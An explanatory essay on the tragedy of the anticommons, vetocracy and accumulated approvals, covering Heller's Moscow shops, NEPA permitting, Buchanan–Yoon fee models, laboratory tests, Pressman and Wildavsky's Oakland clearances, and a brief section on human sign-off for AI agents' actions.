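# The tragedy of the anticommons, vetocracy and the accumulation of required approvals

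## What an anticommons, a vetocracy and a required approval are

An anticommons is a resource that several parties can each block others from using, so anyone who wants to use it needs the consent of all of them. Such a resource tends to be underused. The name is a play on *commons*, a resource that many may use and none may close to others, which tends to be overused. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls a government a vetocracy when so many people and offices can each stop a public decision that few decisions get through. Both ideas depend on the veto, which is one party's power to stop an action by refusing consent, whether that power comes from the law or exists only in practice.

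### Ten heirs and a plot of land

A commons is a resource that several people may use and from which no one may exclude the others. Suppose ten cousins inherit a plot, and each may graze as many goats on it as they like but can't keep the others off. A cousin who adds a goat gets all of the extra milk and bears about a tenth of the damage to the grass. All ten reason the same way, so they keep adding goats until the plot is bare.

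The plot becomes an anticommons if the will instead requires all ten cousins to agree before anyone may build, plant or graze anything there. A house might be worth far more than the weeds, but one cousin who lives abroad and never answers letters can keep the plot empty. So can a cousin who refuses to sign without a double share. A party that withholds consent to get a larger payment or concession is called a holdout. The cousin who refuses gives up one tenth of the gain from the house, and the other nine lose the rest.

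Michael Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, defines a commons as an arrangement in which every owner has the privilege of using the resource and no one has the right to exclude another. In an anticommons, every owner has the right to exclude the others and no one has an effective privilege of use. Each cousin owns the plot on paper, and may even hold a deed, but can't use it if another cousin objects. Parisi, Schulz and Depoorter, in *Duality in Property*, trace the problems of both arrangements to a departure from ordinary ownership, in which the person who may use a thing may also keep others off it. They add that leaving ordinary ownership is much easier than returning to it. The grandmother could split the plot ten ways without anyone's permission, but her grandchildren need ten signatures to put it back together.

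The idea predates Heller. Frank Michelman, a law professor at Harvard, described it in *Ethics, Economics, and the Law of Property* (1982, reprinted 2003). He was disputing the claim that private property is presumptively the efficient arrangement, and he compared it with regimes that were plainly not private property. One was a state of nature, where everybody may use everything. He called its converse a "regulatory regime", in which everyone has rights over every object, so nobody may use any of them unless the others authorize it. The authorization rule could range from strict versions, which required everybody's consent at nearly the same moment, to looser ones, such as the consent of any two people within the same twelve months.

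Michelman's anticommons was a thought experiment. Parisi and colleagues, who credit him with the term, report that he saw almost nothing like it in real property relations, and that his hypothetical example was a wilderness preserve that any person could go to court to protect. Heller then found a real example in Moscow's empty shops. His version was narrower, because it involved a limited number of owners who could block one another, whereas Michelman's let everyone block everyone else. *Common Interest Tragedies*, a later work on property theory, treats Heller's version as the step from an imaginary regime to a category with real examples.

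Another of Michelman's examples shows why the number of required consents matters. A group divides a beach into equal parcels. Some owners want to nap and others want to play their radios, and the noise carries into every adjoining parcel. If the parcels lie in a row, each owner has at most two neighbors, and a chain of two-person bargains, such as swapping places or agreeing on hours, can plausibly settle the dispute. If the parcels form a honeycomb, an owner in the middle has six neighbors, each of whom has six of their own. The owners and their dispute are the same, but more people must agree at once, and Michelman thought the group might do best to elect a legislature.

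### Vetocracy and required approval

In a vetocracy the government's ability to act goes to waste, as a resource does in an anticommons. *Too much law and too little infrastructure* (Fukuyama, The American Interest, 2016) defines a vetocracy as a system in which very many players can stop the government from doing things and few mechanisms exist to force consensus on decisions that affect the common good. A country with many objectors does not meet the definition if somebody can overrule them. Fukuyama's comparison runs from Britain, where the executive can decide a great deal alone, through Germany to the United States, which has a separately elected president, a strong upper house, courts that can overturn legislation, and state governments.

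"Vetocracy" is also a critical term, and an admirer of the same arrangement would call it checks and balances. As Fukuyama acknowledges, the framers of the US Constitution created many of those vetoes deliberately, to keep the central government from tyrannizing its citizens. In his later essay *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done*, Fukuyama extends the term beyond the Constitution to the layers of procedure that have accumulated since the 1960s, and to the corporations, unions, homeowners and nonprofits that can use them to stop what they dislike.

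A required approval, or sign-off, is a rule that an action may not go ahead until a named person or body, the approver, has agreed to it. The term doesn't imply that the rule is good or bad. Examples include a building permit and the second signature on a large company check. An approver who is ill, overworked or undecided stops the action just as one who objects does. A rule that lets the action proceed unless somebody objects within thirty days gives the same people a say, but the action goes ahead if they don't respond in time.

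Parisi and colleagues distinguish "horizontal" cases, in which the holders of exclusion rights exercise them simultaneously, from "vertical" ones, in which they choose in sequence. The difference affects how long approval takes. If five approvers each need a month, the process takes one month when they work at the same time and five months when they work one after another.

### Vetoes that are for sale and vetoes that are not

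The cousin, the permit officer and a neighbor who sues can each leave the same plot empty by vetoing construction. The lawful options for someone who wants to build depend on whose veto it is.

An owner can give up a veto by selling. A cousin who co-owns land can sell their share, and a patent holder can sell a license. The price may be outrageous, but the sale removes that owner's veto.

An official decides on a permit on the public's behalf and may not sell the approval. An applicant who pays the official for a favorable answer commits bribery. The applicant can instead redesign the project, send more evidence or wait. A legislature can also abolish the permit, set a deadline for the decision or hire more people to process applications.

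A litigant has no formal power to refuse a project, but a lawsuit or the threat of one can block it. According to Fukuyama's 2016 essay, many banks and bond issuers will not finance a project while a suit under California's environmental review statute is pending, so the project can stall even if the plaintiff would have lost. Whether money can remove this kind of veto is less clear-cut. Owners are not the only ones who trade their vetoes away. Plaintiffs often settle, and Fukuyama notes that some groups have used California's environmental suits to seek better terms on union contracts, which amounts to selling their consent. Still, only an owner's veto can be lawfully bought out for good. A developer who settles with one plaintiff can soon be sued by another, because any party may file under the California statute and there is no limit on how many times opponents may sue over a project.

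The standard hope for an anticommons is that people will bargain. If the house is worth more than the objections to it, somebody can pay the objectors and still come out ahead. This only works if consent is for sale. So if companies turn out to be good at buying the patent rights they need, we can infer rather little about a project that needs nine permits, which aren't for sale.

### NEPA, the American test case

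Much of the American debate over vetoes concerns the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). Fukuyama calls its reporting requirements the primary mechanism of vetocracy in infrastructure. NEPA binds federal agencies and affects private builders only through them. Before an agency takes a major action, it must study the environmental effects, and granting a permit often counts as such an action. A private solar farm comes under NEPA if it needs federal land, federal money or a federal permit. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), an analysis for the nonprofit Clean Air Task Force, reports that about 95% of installed US solar capacity is on private land and that the vast majority of solar projects fall outside NEPA.

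The study comes in three sizes.

| Level | When an agency uses it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a class that does not normally have significant effects | Days or weeks in practice |
| Environmental assessment | The agency expects no significant effects, or does not know how significant they are | Legal limit of one year |
| Environmental impact statement (EIS) | The agency can reasonably foresee significant effects | Legal limit of two years, or three for extraordinarily complex actions |

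Categorical exclusions, the lightest level of review, are by far the most common. They made up 91% of the roughly 32,000 energy-related reviews that Zapatka and Landau examined, and the two longer forms made up the other 9%. Nearly all of those reviews came from the Department of Energy and the Bureau of Land Management, which looks after much of the federal government's land, so the figure may not hold for other agencies or for roads and dams. For the longer studies, Fukuyama reported in his essay about 350 impact statements and 50,000 assessments a year across the whole government. Those numbers are a decade old, but they suggest that a full EIS is rare. Counting reviews can also mislead, because a repaired fence counts as much as a power line across three states. Zapatka and Landau give a similar warning, and they found that larger solar projects were more likely to get the heavier studies.

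NEPA requires a study but does not dictate the agency's decision. An agency may find and record that a mine will do serious damage, and still approve it. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, states that a finished review neither grants nor denies approval, though an agency may have to complete one before it can issue a permit.

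A duty to write a report can work like a veto, partly because some permits depend on the report. The Federal Permitting Improvement Steering Council has identified dozens of statutes under which agencies issue permits or other authorizations, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one project may need several authorizations from different agencies. Some also require consultation, as when a project may affect a species that the Endangered Species Act protects. State and local governments may require their own approvals. A permit that depends on the NEPA study cannot be issued until the study is finished, so a slow study delays the permit even if no official objects to the project.

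The other part is the courts, where opponents can win under NEPA by showing that the agency followed the procedure badly, for instance by leaving an effect out of the study, but not by showing that it made a bad choice. When opponents win, the court has ordinarily cancelled the agency's decision and sent it back. The builder then has no permit until the agency fixes its paperwork, and opponents may sue over the new version too. NEPA therefore lets many people delay a project, although it gives nobody the right to refuse one.

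The Congressional Research Service described the law as it stood in March 2026, but part of it has since changed. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) calls the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades. EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026) reports that the act changes permitting requirements in four environmental statutes. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) says it also cuts the time allowed for suing over energy projects to 150 days. The general limit for suits against federal agencies is six years. The shorter deadline weakens litigants' power to block a project but doesn't affect an official's power to refuse approval.

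### Approvals in an organization run by AI

Required approvals also appear in proposals for keeping people in charge of AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions (placing an order, changing a program, moving money) as well as answer questions. In an AI-run organization, such agents do most of the work and make most of the routine decisions, though people may still own the organization and answer for it in court. The obvious way for those people to keep control is to require a person's approval before certain actions.

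Like the permit officer's veto, that person's veto comes with the post, and the approver is not supposed to sell it. But unlike the US government, a company usually has somebody at the top who can overrule an approver or scrap the rule the same day, and this difference bears on Fukuyama's definition.

When people must approve what AI agents do, an added approval can add control, delay, both or neither. It adds control if the approver understands the action and would refuse a bad one, and delay if the work has to wait for the answer. It may well do both, in which case the control has to be weighed against the delay. Rubber-stamping, in which the approver signs at once without looking, adds neither. If a request sits in the approver's queue for a week and the approver then signs it unread, the approval adds only delay.

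## The case that many vetoes leave resources unused

### Moscow's empty shops

A year after Russia's government privatized the country's shops, many in Moscow still had bare shelves. Merchants sold almost anything from thousands of metal kiosks on the pavement, in temperatures down to minus forty. Yegor Gaidar, who led the government's economic reforms, asked Heller, then advising Russia on property markets, why the merchants didn't move into the shops. Heller tells the story in his later book, *The Gridlock Economy*, in a passage reproduced on the bookseller Porchlight Books' page for it.

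Heller's answer was that too many people could refuse a shopkeeper. In the Soviet Union the state owned all the land, and a tangle of agencies administered the rights to use it. *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* (Sawers, 2010), a long attack on Heller's explanation, describes how Soviet law ranked property, with the state's at the top and personal belongings at the bottom. The higher a thing ranked, the more officials had to agree before anyone could change its use. Many of the agencies kept some of their authority when communism fell. Heller sorted the parties with an interest in a shop into owners, users, regulators and "balance-sheet holders", the bodies that carried the building on their books. He counted thirteen governmental and quasi-governmental bodies with a role in deciding how anyone could use commercial property.

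The required signatures had mattered less under Soviet rule, because officials had little freedom to act for themselves. After 1991, they could choose to refuse approval or demand payment for it. A merchant who had a deal with the occupant of a shop might still need the consent of a balance-sheet holder and several regulators.

Heller found support in other kinds of property. The more consents Soviet law had required, the less the property was used afterwards. Cars, as personal belongings, had the least protection under Soviet law, and private taxis appeared almost at once. Single-family flats passed quickly to the people living in them. The *komunalka*, a large flat in which several families shared a kitchen and a bathroom, took much longer to turn back into one home, and shops did worst of all.

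The *komunalka* also shows how hard it is to reassemble divided rights. A buyer who wants the whole flat has to get every family to leave, and a single family can block the plan by refusing. Heller warned that reassembling rights "can be brutal and slow", and he advised governments to pay more attention to what each bundle of rights contains when they first hand it out. Clarifying who owns each fragment doesn't help a merchant who needs all of them. Heller claimed that the storefronts would have stayed empty even with clear titles, honest officials and the rule of law.

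### Credit, taxes, bribes and the mafia

Sawers thinks Russia had kiosks because traders could not borrow and it was dangerous to grow their businesses, the same reasons that Lagos or Lima might have market stalls. He sees no need for a special explanation, since street traders outnumber proper shops in most poor countries, and few of those countries went through a botched privatization.

Bank credit equaled 13% of Russia's GDP, against 120% in developed economies, and loans under $20,000 were practically unavailable. An entrepreneur might raise enough cash to stock a kiosk but not a store. A lender could also haul away a kiosk if the borrower stopped paying, which mattered when the courts were weak and many owners could not say where their land ended.

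A kiosk that grew into a shop was easier for tax inspectors to visit because it had a fixed address, and in 1995 Moscow firms had to file 23 tax forms every quarter. Officials demanded larger bribes from businesses that looked richer, so a kiosk with a few shelves of stock paid little. If an official demanded too much, the owner could move the kiosk to another district. In one survey, 90% of Russian managers reported paying protection money to the mafia. Sawers argues that these burdens fell hardest on mid-sized businesses such as ordinary shops, because the largest firms could lobby or hire fixers and the smallest could hide.

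Sawers's strongest criticism is of Heller's comparison between kinds of property. The comparison works only if corruption, weak courts and unclear titles were about equally bad for shops, flats and cars, which Heller asserted but did not show. Sawers cites estimates that Russian businesses paid roughly $33 billion a year in bribes, while individuals paid a little under $3 billion. Fire inspectors constantly made demands on businesses but had no reason to visit private homes. The taxis also have a more ordinary explanation, which is that anyone who already owns a car can start carrying passengers without further investment. Americans began doing this in 1914 without a legacy of Soviet property law, and within a year the United States had 62,000 of these "jitneys".

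The Polish evidence is more ambiguous than Sawers acknowledges. Poland also had kiosks after communism, but they vanished within a year as traders moved into vacant shops. Sawers partly attributes this to easier borrowing, yet Polish bank credit was only 20% of GDP, much closer to Russia's 13% than to the 120% of rich countries. The two countries differed far more in extortion, and only 8% of Polish managers reported paying the mafia. But Warsaw's shopkeepers also faced fewer inspections than Moscow's and paid fewer bribes and fines. If fewer inspections meant that fewer people could shut a shop, Poland also fits Heller's account.

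The evidence on bribery has the same problem. Sawers objects that a fire inspector owns no part of the building. This is a fair objection to a theory of property, but the inspector can still close the shop, which counts as a veto for the question of whether vetoes leave resources unused. Sawers also reports that Russian agencies did not coordinate their bribes. Each agency set its own to bring in as much as it could, whereas the Party in the Soviet Union had punished officials who asked for too much. In parts of Moscow, gangs had bought complete control from the local government. Elsewhere, brokers would supply every permit a trader needed for as little as $100. Kiosk owners praised the mafia for naming a price at the start and sticking to it. Moscow seems to have had too many vetoes, and some people made a living by collecting them.

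So Heller's claim is weaker than its fame suggests, though part of it survives. The number of vetoes cannot by itself explain why shops failed where kiosks thrived, since by one account a kiosk needed approval from forty agencies. Nobody measured how many storefronts stood empty, or how many of them simpler property rights would have filled. Sawers allows that simpler rights might help entrepreneurs, but expects credit and honest inspectors to help much more. His evidence is compatible with the idea that many officials, each charging separately for consent, held back business in Moscow, but how much they did so compared with everything else is unknown.

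He also objects to the word "anticommons". People call something an anticommons only after judging it underused, so the label includes a judgment that needs a standard of comparison.

### How separate fees add up

In *Symmetric Tragedies*, Buchanan and Yoon (2000) compare how much a resource is used when several people can veto its use with how much a single owner would allow. Their model keeps the vetoes found in Moscow and leaves out the city's other problems. A vacant lot beside a village is convenient for parking, and there is plenty more parking a mile away. One person can issue green permits for the lot and another can issue red ones, and a driver needs one of each to park there.

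Suppose that 120 cars would use the lot if it were free, and that every dollar on the monthly price keeps one car away. A single owner would charge $60, which brings in 60 cars and $3,600, the most that any price can earn. If the owner's power is split between two holders who each charge $30 at first, the total is still $60, and each holder collects $1,800. But the green holder can earn more by raising its price to $45. Fifteen drivers leave, and the 45 who stay pay the green holder $2,025, a gain of $225. The red holder, still charging $30, drops to $1,350, a loss of $450.

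The green holder ignores that loss. The red holder then raises the red fee, the green holder adjusts, and the fees settle at $40 each, where neither holder can gain by changing only their own fee. Forty cars park in the lot, and each holder earns $1,600, less than at the start.

The general result takes only a few lines. Let Q be the number of uses and P the total price, with Q = a − bP, where a is the number of uses if the resource were free and b is the number lost for each extra dollar. There are n holders, and each sets a fee p while taking the other fees as given. When a holder raises the fee slightly, the gain per dollar of increase is Q, because Q users go on paying. The loss per dollar is bp, because b users leave and each was paying p. The holder stops raising the fee when the two are equal, at Q = bp, so every holder charges Q/b and the total price is nQ/b. Putting that price into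 the demand equation gives

Q = a − nQ, so Q = a/(n + 1) and p = a/(b(n + 1)).

Together the holders collect na²/(b(n + 1)²), and that sum shrinks with every holder after the first. For the parking lot, where a is 120 and b is 1, it comes out like this:

| Veto holders | Fee each charges | Total price | Cars | Revenue per holder | Revenue of all holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | $60 | 60 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
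| 2 | $40 | $80 | 40 | $1,600 | $3,200 |
| 5 | $20 | $100 | 20 | $400 | $2,000 |
| 10 | about $11 | about $109 | about 11 | about $119 | about $1,190 |

Each of the five holders charges only a third of what the single owner charged, but a driver pays two-thirds more in total. If one holder cut its fee and the others did not, that holder would lose money, and most of the benefit would go to the other four.

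Overuse produces the same losses as underuse. If two people may each let cars into the lot and neither can turn away the other's, 80 cars enter and the two again collect $3,200 between them. With five such people, 100 cars enter and the five collect $2,000 between them. Buchanan and Yoon emphasize this symmetry, although the losses match exactly only when demand is a straight line.

In their parking lot, the lost revenue is the entire loss, because the drivers are all alike and pay exactly what a space there is worth to them. Where users differ, some would have paid less than the resource was worth to them, and they lose too. In *Fragmentation in Property*, Schulz, Parisi and Depoorter make the same calculation for two patents that are useful only together. One owner of both would license the technology to half of the firms that might want it, while two separate owners would license it to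 a third. A single owner is a worse benchmark for patents than for the parking lot, because one firm's use of a technique doesn't crowd out another's. Once the technique has been invented, the most useful price would be zero, and even a single owner would charge more than that.

### Fees set one after another

So far the holders have set their fees at the same time. Required approvals often come one after another, which affects both their price and how long they take.

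Suppose the green holder announces a fixed fee before the red holder sets one. The red holder does best by charging half the difference between the green fee and $120, the price at which the last driver gives up. The green holder can predict this and does best by charging $60. The red holder then charges $30, so the total is $90 and only 30 cars park. The green holder makes $1,800, which is $200 more than when the two set their fees simultaneously, and the red holder makes $900. Together they collect $2,700, less than the $3,200 they made with simultaneous fees and much less than a single owner's $3,600.

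Schulz and colleagues get the same answer for an author who sets a royalty on each copy of a book before the publisher sets the cover price. A quarter of the potential readers buy the book, compared with half if the author sold it directly.

When holders choose in turn, each takes half of the gap that the earlier ones left, so every added holder halves use, and n holders reduce it to a/2ⁿ. Three holders leave 15 cars in the lot, and five leave fewer than four. If the five chose at the same time, they would leave 20.

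Vetoes exercised in sequence sometimes do less damage than vetoes exercised at the same time. Schulz and colleagues also look at cases in which the holders decide how much to contribute to a joint project. Shop owners in an arcade, for example, might each choose how much to spend on their own windows and on the passage they share. If one owner spends more, the next gains by spending more too. An owner who goes first knows this and spends extra to encourage the other, so the arcade ends up better than if they had decided at the same time, though still worse than if a single landlord had decided. When the holders set fees instead, a low first fee lets the next holder charge more, so the first holder has no reason to keep its fee low.

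A holder can also shrink a project without stopping it. In another of their examples, one person owns a plot and another has kept the right to graze sheep there. The owner wants to build a hotel, and the grazier agrees in return for a share of the takings. The grazier does best by taking half. The owner then keeps only half of what any extra work brings in, and so puts in half the effort that a sole owner would. Because the hotel still gets built, counting blocked projects would not reveal this loss.

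### What the model takes for granted

These results depend on the holders naming their prices separately. Ten cousins who jointly own a plot can each veto its sale, but if they have agreed to split the proceeds equally, they all gain equally from a higher price, so they will want the price that a single owner would want. Parisi, Schulz and Depoorter, in *Symmetry and Asymmetry in Property*, distinguish joint owners from people who hold separate fragments. Someone who names a price for a separate fragment affects both whether the deal can happen and how much of the gain each party gets. A cousin who demands a double share acts like a permit holder in this respect.

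The model also assumes that permit holders can't strike a joint bargain. Two holders charging $40 each could agree to go back to $30 each and earn $200 more apiece. Five holders would each gain $320 from a similar agreement, though more people would have to keep to it. Buchanan and Yoon say that such contracts would bring mutual gains, but they assume that for some reason the parties can't make them. They also observe that the people able to exclude others are usually few, which should make a deal easier than it is among the many users of a commons. Most of the evidence on whether holders do reach such agreements comes from biomedical patents.

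Schulz and colleagues expect property to become too fragmented over time, even when owners are careful, because it is easier to split than to put back together. An owner who is unsure of a property's best future use has to guess how far to split it, and will sometimes guess wrong. If the owner splits it too little, the mistake gets corrected, but excess fragments tend to remain.

Finally, the holders in the model want a fee for their consent, but many officials are not allowed to take one and can refuse only for cause. Buchanan and Yoon also concede that no payment will persuade a real zealot. However, Parisi and colleagues get much the same result when they replace the fee with the strictness of each agency's requirements.

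### Laboratory tests

Depoorter and Vanneste (2006), in *Putting Humpty Dumpty Back Together*, tested whether people with a veto to sell charge as much as the model implies. They had about 300 college students each imagine owning one of five parts of a resource. Each part was worth $50 on its own, and a buyer wanted to put several of them together. The students named the lowest price they would accept while trying to make as much money as they could.

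One test varied how many parts the buyer needed, which changes how much of a veto each owner has. An owner can block a buyer who needs all five parts, but a buyer who needs only two can go elsewhere. Parisi, Schulz and Depoorter (2003), in *Simultaneous and Sequential Anticommons*, had predicted that losses would grow as the parts depended more on one another. The asking prices fit that prediction, with 20 students answering each version:

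| Parts the buyer needed | Average asking price for a $50 part |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | $65 |
| 3 of 5 | $70 |
| 4 of 5 | $76 |
| 5 of 5 | $100 |

A buyer who needed every part would have had to pay $500 for parts worth $250. Asking prices rose most at the last step, when each owner gained a complete veto. But veto power does not explain the whole markup. An owner whom the buyer can easily replace should ask for little more than $50, yet these students asked for $65. Close to a third of the extra $50 they asked for in the strictest case may just reflect how people price things when a buyer seems keen.

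In another test, Depoorter and Vanneste told 84 students how much the buyer stood to make. At every level from $300 to $10,000, the average student wanted about 26% of it. There were five owners, so an average above 20% added up to more than the buyer's whole gain. For the $10,000 project, the five prices totaled $12,300.

The students did even worse when the project was risky. When it had a one-in-ten chance of paying off, they asked on average for about 14% of the best possible profit, as if success were certain. Five such prices added up to seven times the project's expected value. When the chance was one in a hundred, they added up to 57 times the expected value. If real owners think this way, speculative projects will suffer most, because the prize is large and easy to picture and the odds are easy to ignore. But these were hypothetical prices that students named before any haggling,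 and real owners may well settle for less than they first ask.

In *From "Tragedy" to "Disaster"* (Vanneste, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2006), thirty psychology students in groups of three acted out the situation in a board game instead of imagining it. Each player began with 20,000 game euros and a share in two amusement parks. One park was a commons. Every seventh turn, each player could take any amount of money from it, and the park lost an attraction for every 2,000 euros taken. The other park was an anticommons, divided into two halves. On the same turns, each player could bid for a half and had to name a price for letting someone else have it. The highest bidder got the half only if the bid exceeded the other two players' prices combined.

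The players took an average of 4,523 euros at a time from the first park. They asked an average of 26,797 euros for their consent at the second, more than any player had at the start. A buyer had to exceed two such prices, and although players could borrow from the bank, only one of the ten groups had sold both halves by the end of the game. Asking prices did not clearly fall over the five rounds.

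Vanneste and colleagues conclude that an anticommons is a greater social threat than a commons, and their second study, which used written scenarios instead of a board game, also suggested this. The board game is weak evidence for that comparison. A player who took money from the first park saw its attractions disappear and risked putting it into debt, while a player could demand an absurdly high price at the second without penalty. The rewards also differed, because a withdrawal from the first park was a single payment, but whoever acquired half of the second could charge the others each time they landed on it. The game is more convincing as a test of whether three people with vetoes will demand too much to reach a deal, and nine groups out of ten failed to get both halves of the second park into private hands.

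## The case that accumulated approvals stall public projects

Many officials who can delay a highway or a power line have no fee to collect and want it built. Fukuyama and a growing group of American liberals argue that public projects stall anyway because each one needs so many approvals.

### Fukuyama's argument

Fukuyama set out the argument in his 2014 book *Political Order and Political Decay* and applied it to infrastructure in his 2016 essay for The American Interest. He blames the Constitution's checks combined with two later changes. The two parties in Congress moved so far apart that they hardly overlap, and interest groups became numerous, rich and professionally run. The checks alone can't explain the problem, since the United States already had them when its infrastructure was the best in the world. Politicians used to bargain their way past these checks, but now a minority can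 use them to block a majority.

Individual projects stall because American governments tend to duplicate powers instead of dividing them. Fukuyama lists eight federal bodies with overlapping authority over the environment, including the Army Corps of Engineers and a council on historic preservation. California duplicates much of this with its own agencies and review statute. No single official is responsible for finishing a large project.

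He compares American projects with European ones. Oakland began trying to deepen its harbor for larger container ships in the late 1970s, but lawsuits delayed completion until the mid-1990s. Rotterdam deepened its harbor far more quickly at around the same time. In Germany, a single authority typically reviews a project in about six months and grants or refuses the whole application at once. Opponents have one month to sue, and officials involve the public early, while the plans can still change.

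Two harbors are thin evidence, and Fukuyama says a more detailed comparison of countries would help. He also concedes that Berlin's new airport was years late, and that Britain, which has the fewest vetoes of his three countries, had debated a runway at Heathrow at great length. Projects also need money, and requiring fewer approvals would not have made up the shortfall in US highway funding. Republicans in Congress had blocked increases in the gas tax since the early 1990s, so the fund that pays for highways fell behind inflation.

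Fukuyama also argues that the people who use these vetoes are often not the people the law was meant to empower. In a law firm's count that he cites, established environmental groups filed only 13% of the suits under California's environmental review statute, and other government agencies filed 11%. Because consultants and lawyers are expensive, a system meant to give ordinary citizens a say works best for people who can afford them.

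He objects to the number of safeguards without claiming that any one of them is unreasonable, and he agrees that governments should study a project's environmental effects before building it. Defending a particular rule therefore does little to refute his argument, but the argument is also hard to act on, because somebody has to pick which reasonable rule to drop.

### Liberals who want less procedure

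Conservatives have long complained about red tape, but much of the recent argument against it comes from people who want government to do more. The law professor Nicholas Bagley made the legal version of this argument in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). Lawyers usually defend strict agency procedures as a way to make unelected officials legitimate and to keep special interests from capturing agencies. Bagley argues that procedures serve both aims less directly than lawyers assume and may even worsen the problems they are supposed to fix.

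Bagley begins with a puzzle that he also describes in a post for the legal blog Notice & Comment. Republicans in Congress had promoted several bills that would add steps to federal rulemaking, knowing that the steps would hamstring the agencies. If opponents of regulation see added procedure as a way to reduce regulation, Bagley thinks his friends on the left should stop treating procedure as neutral. However, steps that slow rulemaking don't necessarily slow public projects such as bridges.

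According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the journalist Ezra Klein and other "abundance liberals" took up Bagley's argument. In *Abundance* (2025), Klein and Derek Thompson apply it to housing, trains and clean energy, which they think Democratic states and cities have made far too hard to build. They put much of the blame on good intentions. A city that wants cheap apartments also requires the builder to pay union wages, hire local contractors and use green materials.

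Marc Dunkelman's *Why Nothing Works* (2025) is more of a history. It argues that American progressives have always wanted both to give public officials enough power to do large things and to protect people from officials who have it. The second impulse won out after the 1960s, partly in reaction to men like Robert Moses, who drove highways through New York neighborhoods whose residents had no way to stop him. Dunkelman thinks the correction went too far, though he does not want a return to Moses's way of building.

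### Why approvals pile up

Accumulated requirements are seldom cut back, even though many people dislike the total, and federal purchasing shows why. The rules run to hundreds of pages and cover everything from office furniture to fighter jets. Fukuyama says officials added some of them after corruption scandals long past, and others to steer contracts toward small businesses or those owned by women and minorities. Each rule has a purpose that its defenders can name, and many benefit people who would notice their removal.

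The delay caused by one more rule is easy to overlook. Suppose a project already needs 70 approvals, one after another, and each takes three weeks, so the applicant waits about four years. Another approval adds three weeks, or 1.4%, which seems a small delay to accept for preventing a repeat of the last scandal. The lawmakers who added each of the first 70 could have reasoned the same way.

Officials are also more likely to be blamed for dropping a check than for keeping one. An official who drops a check just before a bribery case will have to explain the decision to reporters. If the official keeps it, a few thousand applicants each lose some weeks, and most never learn which rule caused the delay. Fukuyama observes that powerful groups lobby against regulating business, while few people lobby against regulating government itself.

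Federal agencies generally have to follow a set procedure even to simplify their own rules. Under a 1946 law, an agency that wants to change a rule must publish the proposal, invite public comments and show that it considered them. A major change can draw hundreds of thousands of comments, and people who think the agency ignored theirs can sue. Congress cut several required approvals in the permitting law of December 2026, but adding a requirement to a single project takes much less than an act of Congress.

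### Seventy clearances in Oakland

In the late 1960s, a decade before the harbor dispute, the federal Economic Development Administration tried to create jobs for unemployed minority residents of Oakland by funding public works, including work at the airport. The program had money and few determined opponents. By Fukuyama's account, the government spent most of a decade on it and then gave up.

In *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky tried to explain why a program that nearly everyone favored produced so little. They counted about 70 separate clearances that the program needed from federal, state and local bodies. *The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective on the book, identifies their main diagnosis as what they called "the complexity of joint action." The participants agreed on the goal but differed in how urgent they thought it was, or in what other work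 they had to do at the time.

Their arithmetic made the book famous. If a program needs n clearances, and each is granted with probability p regardless of the others, the chance of getting all of them is pⁿ. With 70 clearances, a 99% chance at each gives the program a 49.5% chance overall. At 95% each, the overall chance falls to 2.8%, and at 90% to 0.06%, or about one in 1,600. When each clearance has a 90% chance, seven are enough to bring the overall chance below 50%.

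Many large projects get finished despite needing dozens of agreements, which Pressman and Wildavsky's calculation, taken literally, would make very unlikely. *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (Bowen 1982) keeps the probability theory but changes what happens after a refusal. In the original calculation, one refusal ends the program, but in practice the applicant can come back with a better map or a smaller request, or wait for a different official.

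If an applicant may try k times for a clearance, and each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, because the clearance fails only if every try fails. With three tries at 90% each, that chance is 0.999, and the chance of getting 70 such clearances is about 0.93.

| Chance that one request succeeds | All 70 succeed, one try each | Up to two tries each | Up to three tries each |
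|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.495 | 0.993 | above 0.999 |
| 95% | 0.028 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.0006 | 0.495 | 0.93 |

Bowen discusses three tactics besides persistence. An applicant can package clearances so that one meeting settles several. If ten packages replace the 70 separate requests and each still has a 90% chance of approval, the program's chance on a single try rises from 0.0006 to 0.35. An applicant can also start a bandwagon, because officials may agree more readily once others have. The last tactic is to shrink the policy until it needs fewer clearances, which works but gives the city less.

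Bowen's optimism has limits, because a second try doesn't always have the same chance as the first. An agency that refused for a good reason in March will probably refuse for the same reason in June. Agreements also don't always last, and Pressman and Wildavsky noted that participants had to maintain them as well as reach them. If each of 70 approvals has a 2% chance of lapsing in any one year, perhaps because an official leaves or a permit expires, the chance that at least one lapses that year is 76%. Early approvals are therefore more likely to lapse when a project has to wait longer for the later ones.

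Under Bowen's correction, 0.0006 is the probability that all 70 approvers agree at the first request. Almost every such project will therefore meet at least one refusal, but most will be delayed rather than stopped. Pressman and Wildavsky estimated that the Oakland approvals would have taken four and a half years even if everything went well, or a little over three weeks per clearance if they came one after another. If one request in ten fails and the applicant repeats it until it succeeds, the 70 clearances take about 78 requests, which adds six months. If half of all requests failed, the project would need about 140 requests and nine years to get through.

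A count of rejected applications would miss most of the harm. Years of delay raise a project's costs through wages, interest and rising prices, and the changes applicants make to avoid another refusal raise them further.

### What a mile of highway costs

The best-known evidence on cost comes from the interstate highways. They are a good subject because a mile of interstate is fairly similar from one state to another, and the federal government paid 90% of the cost. In 1956 officials expected the system to take about thirteen years and $192 billion of federal money, in 2016 dollars. It took more than forty years and $504 billion.

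Brooks and Liscow (2021), in *Infrastructure Costs*, digitized each state's annual interstate spending from 1956 onward and matched it with the opening date of nearly every mile built by 1993. They left out Alaska, Hawaii and the District of Columbia, and counted only new construction, including land and engineering. In 2016 dollars, a mile cost $8.5 million from 1958 to 1963. By the mid-1980s the cost had roughly tripled, rising by about $16 million. The upward trend began around 1970.

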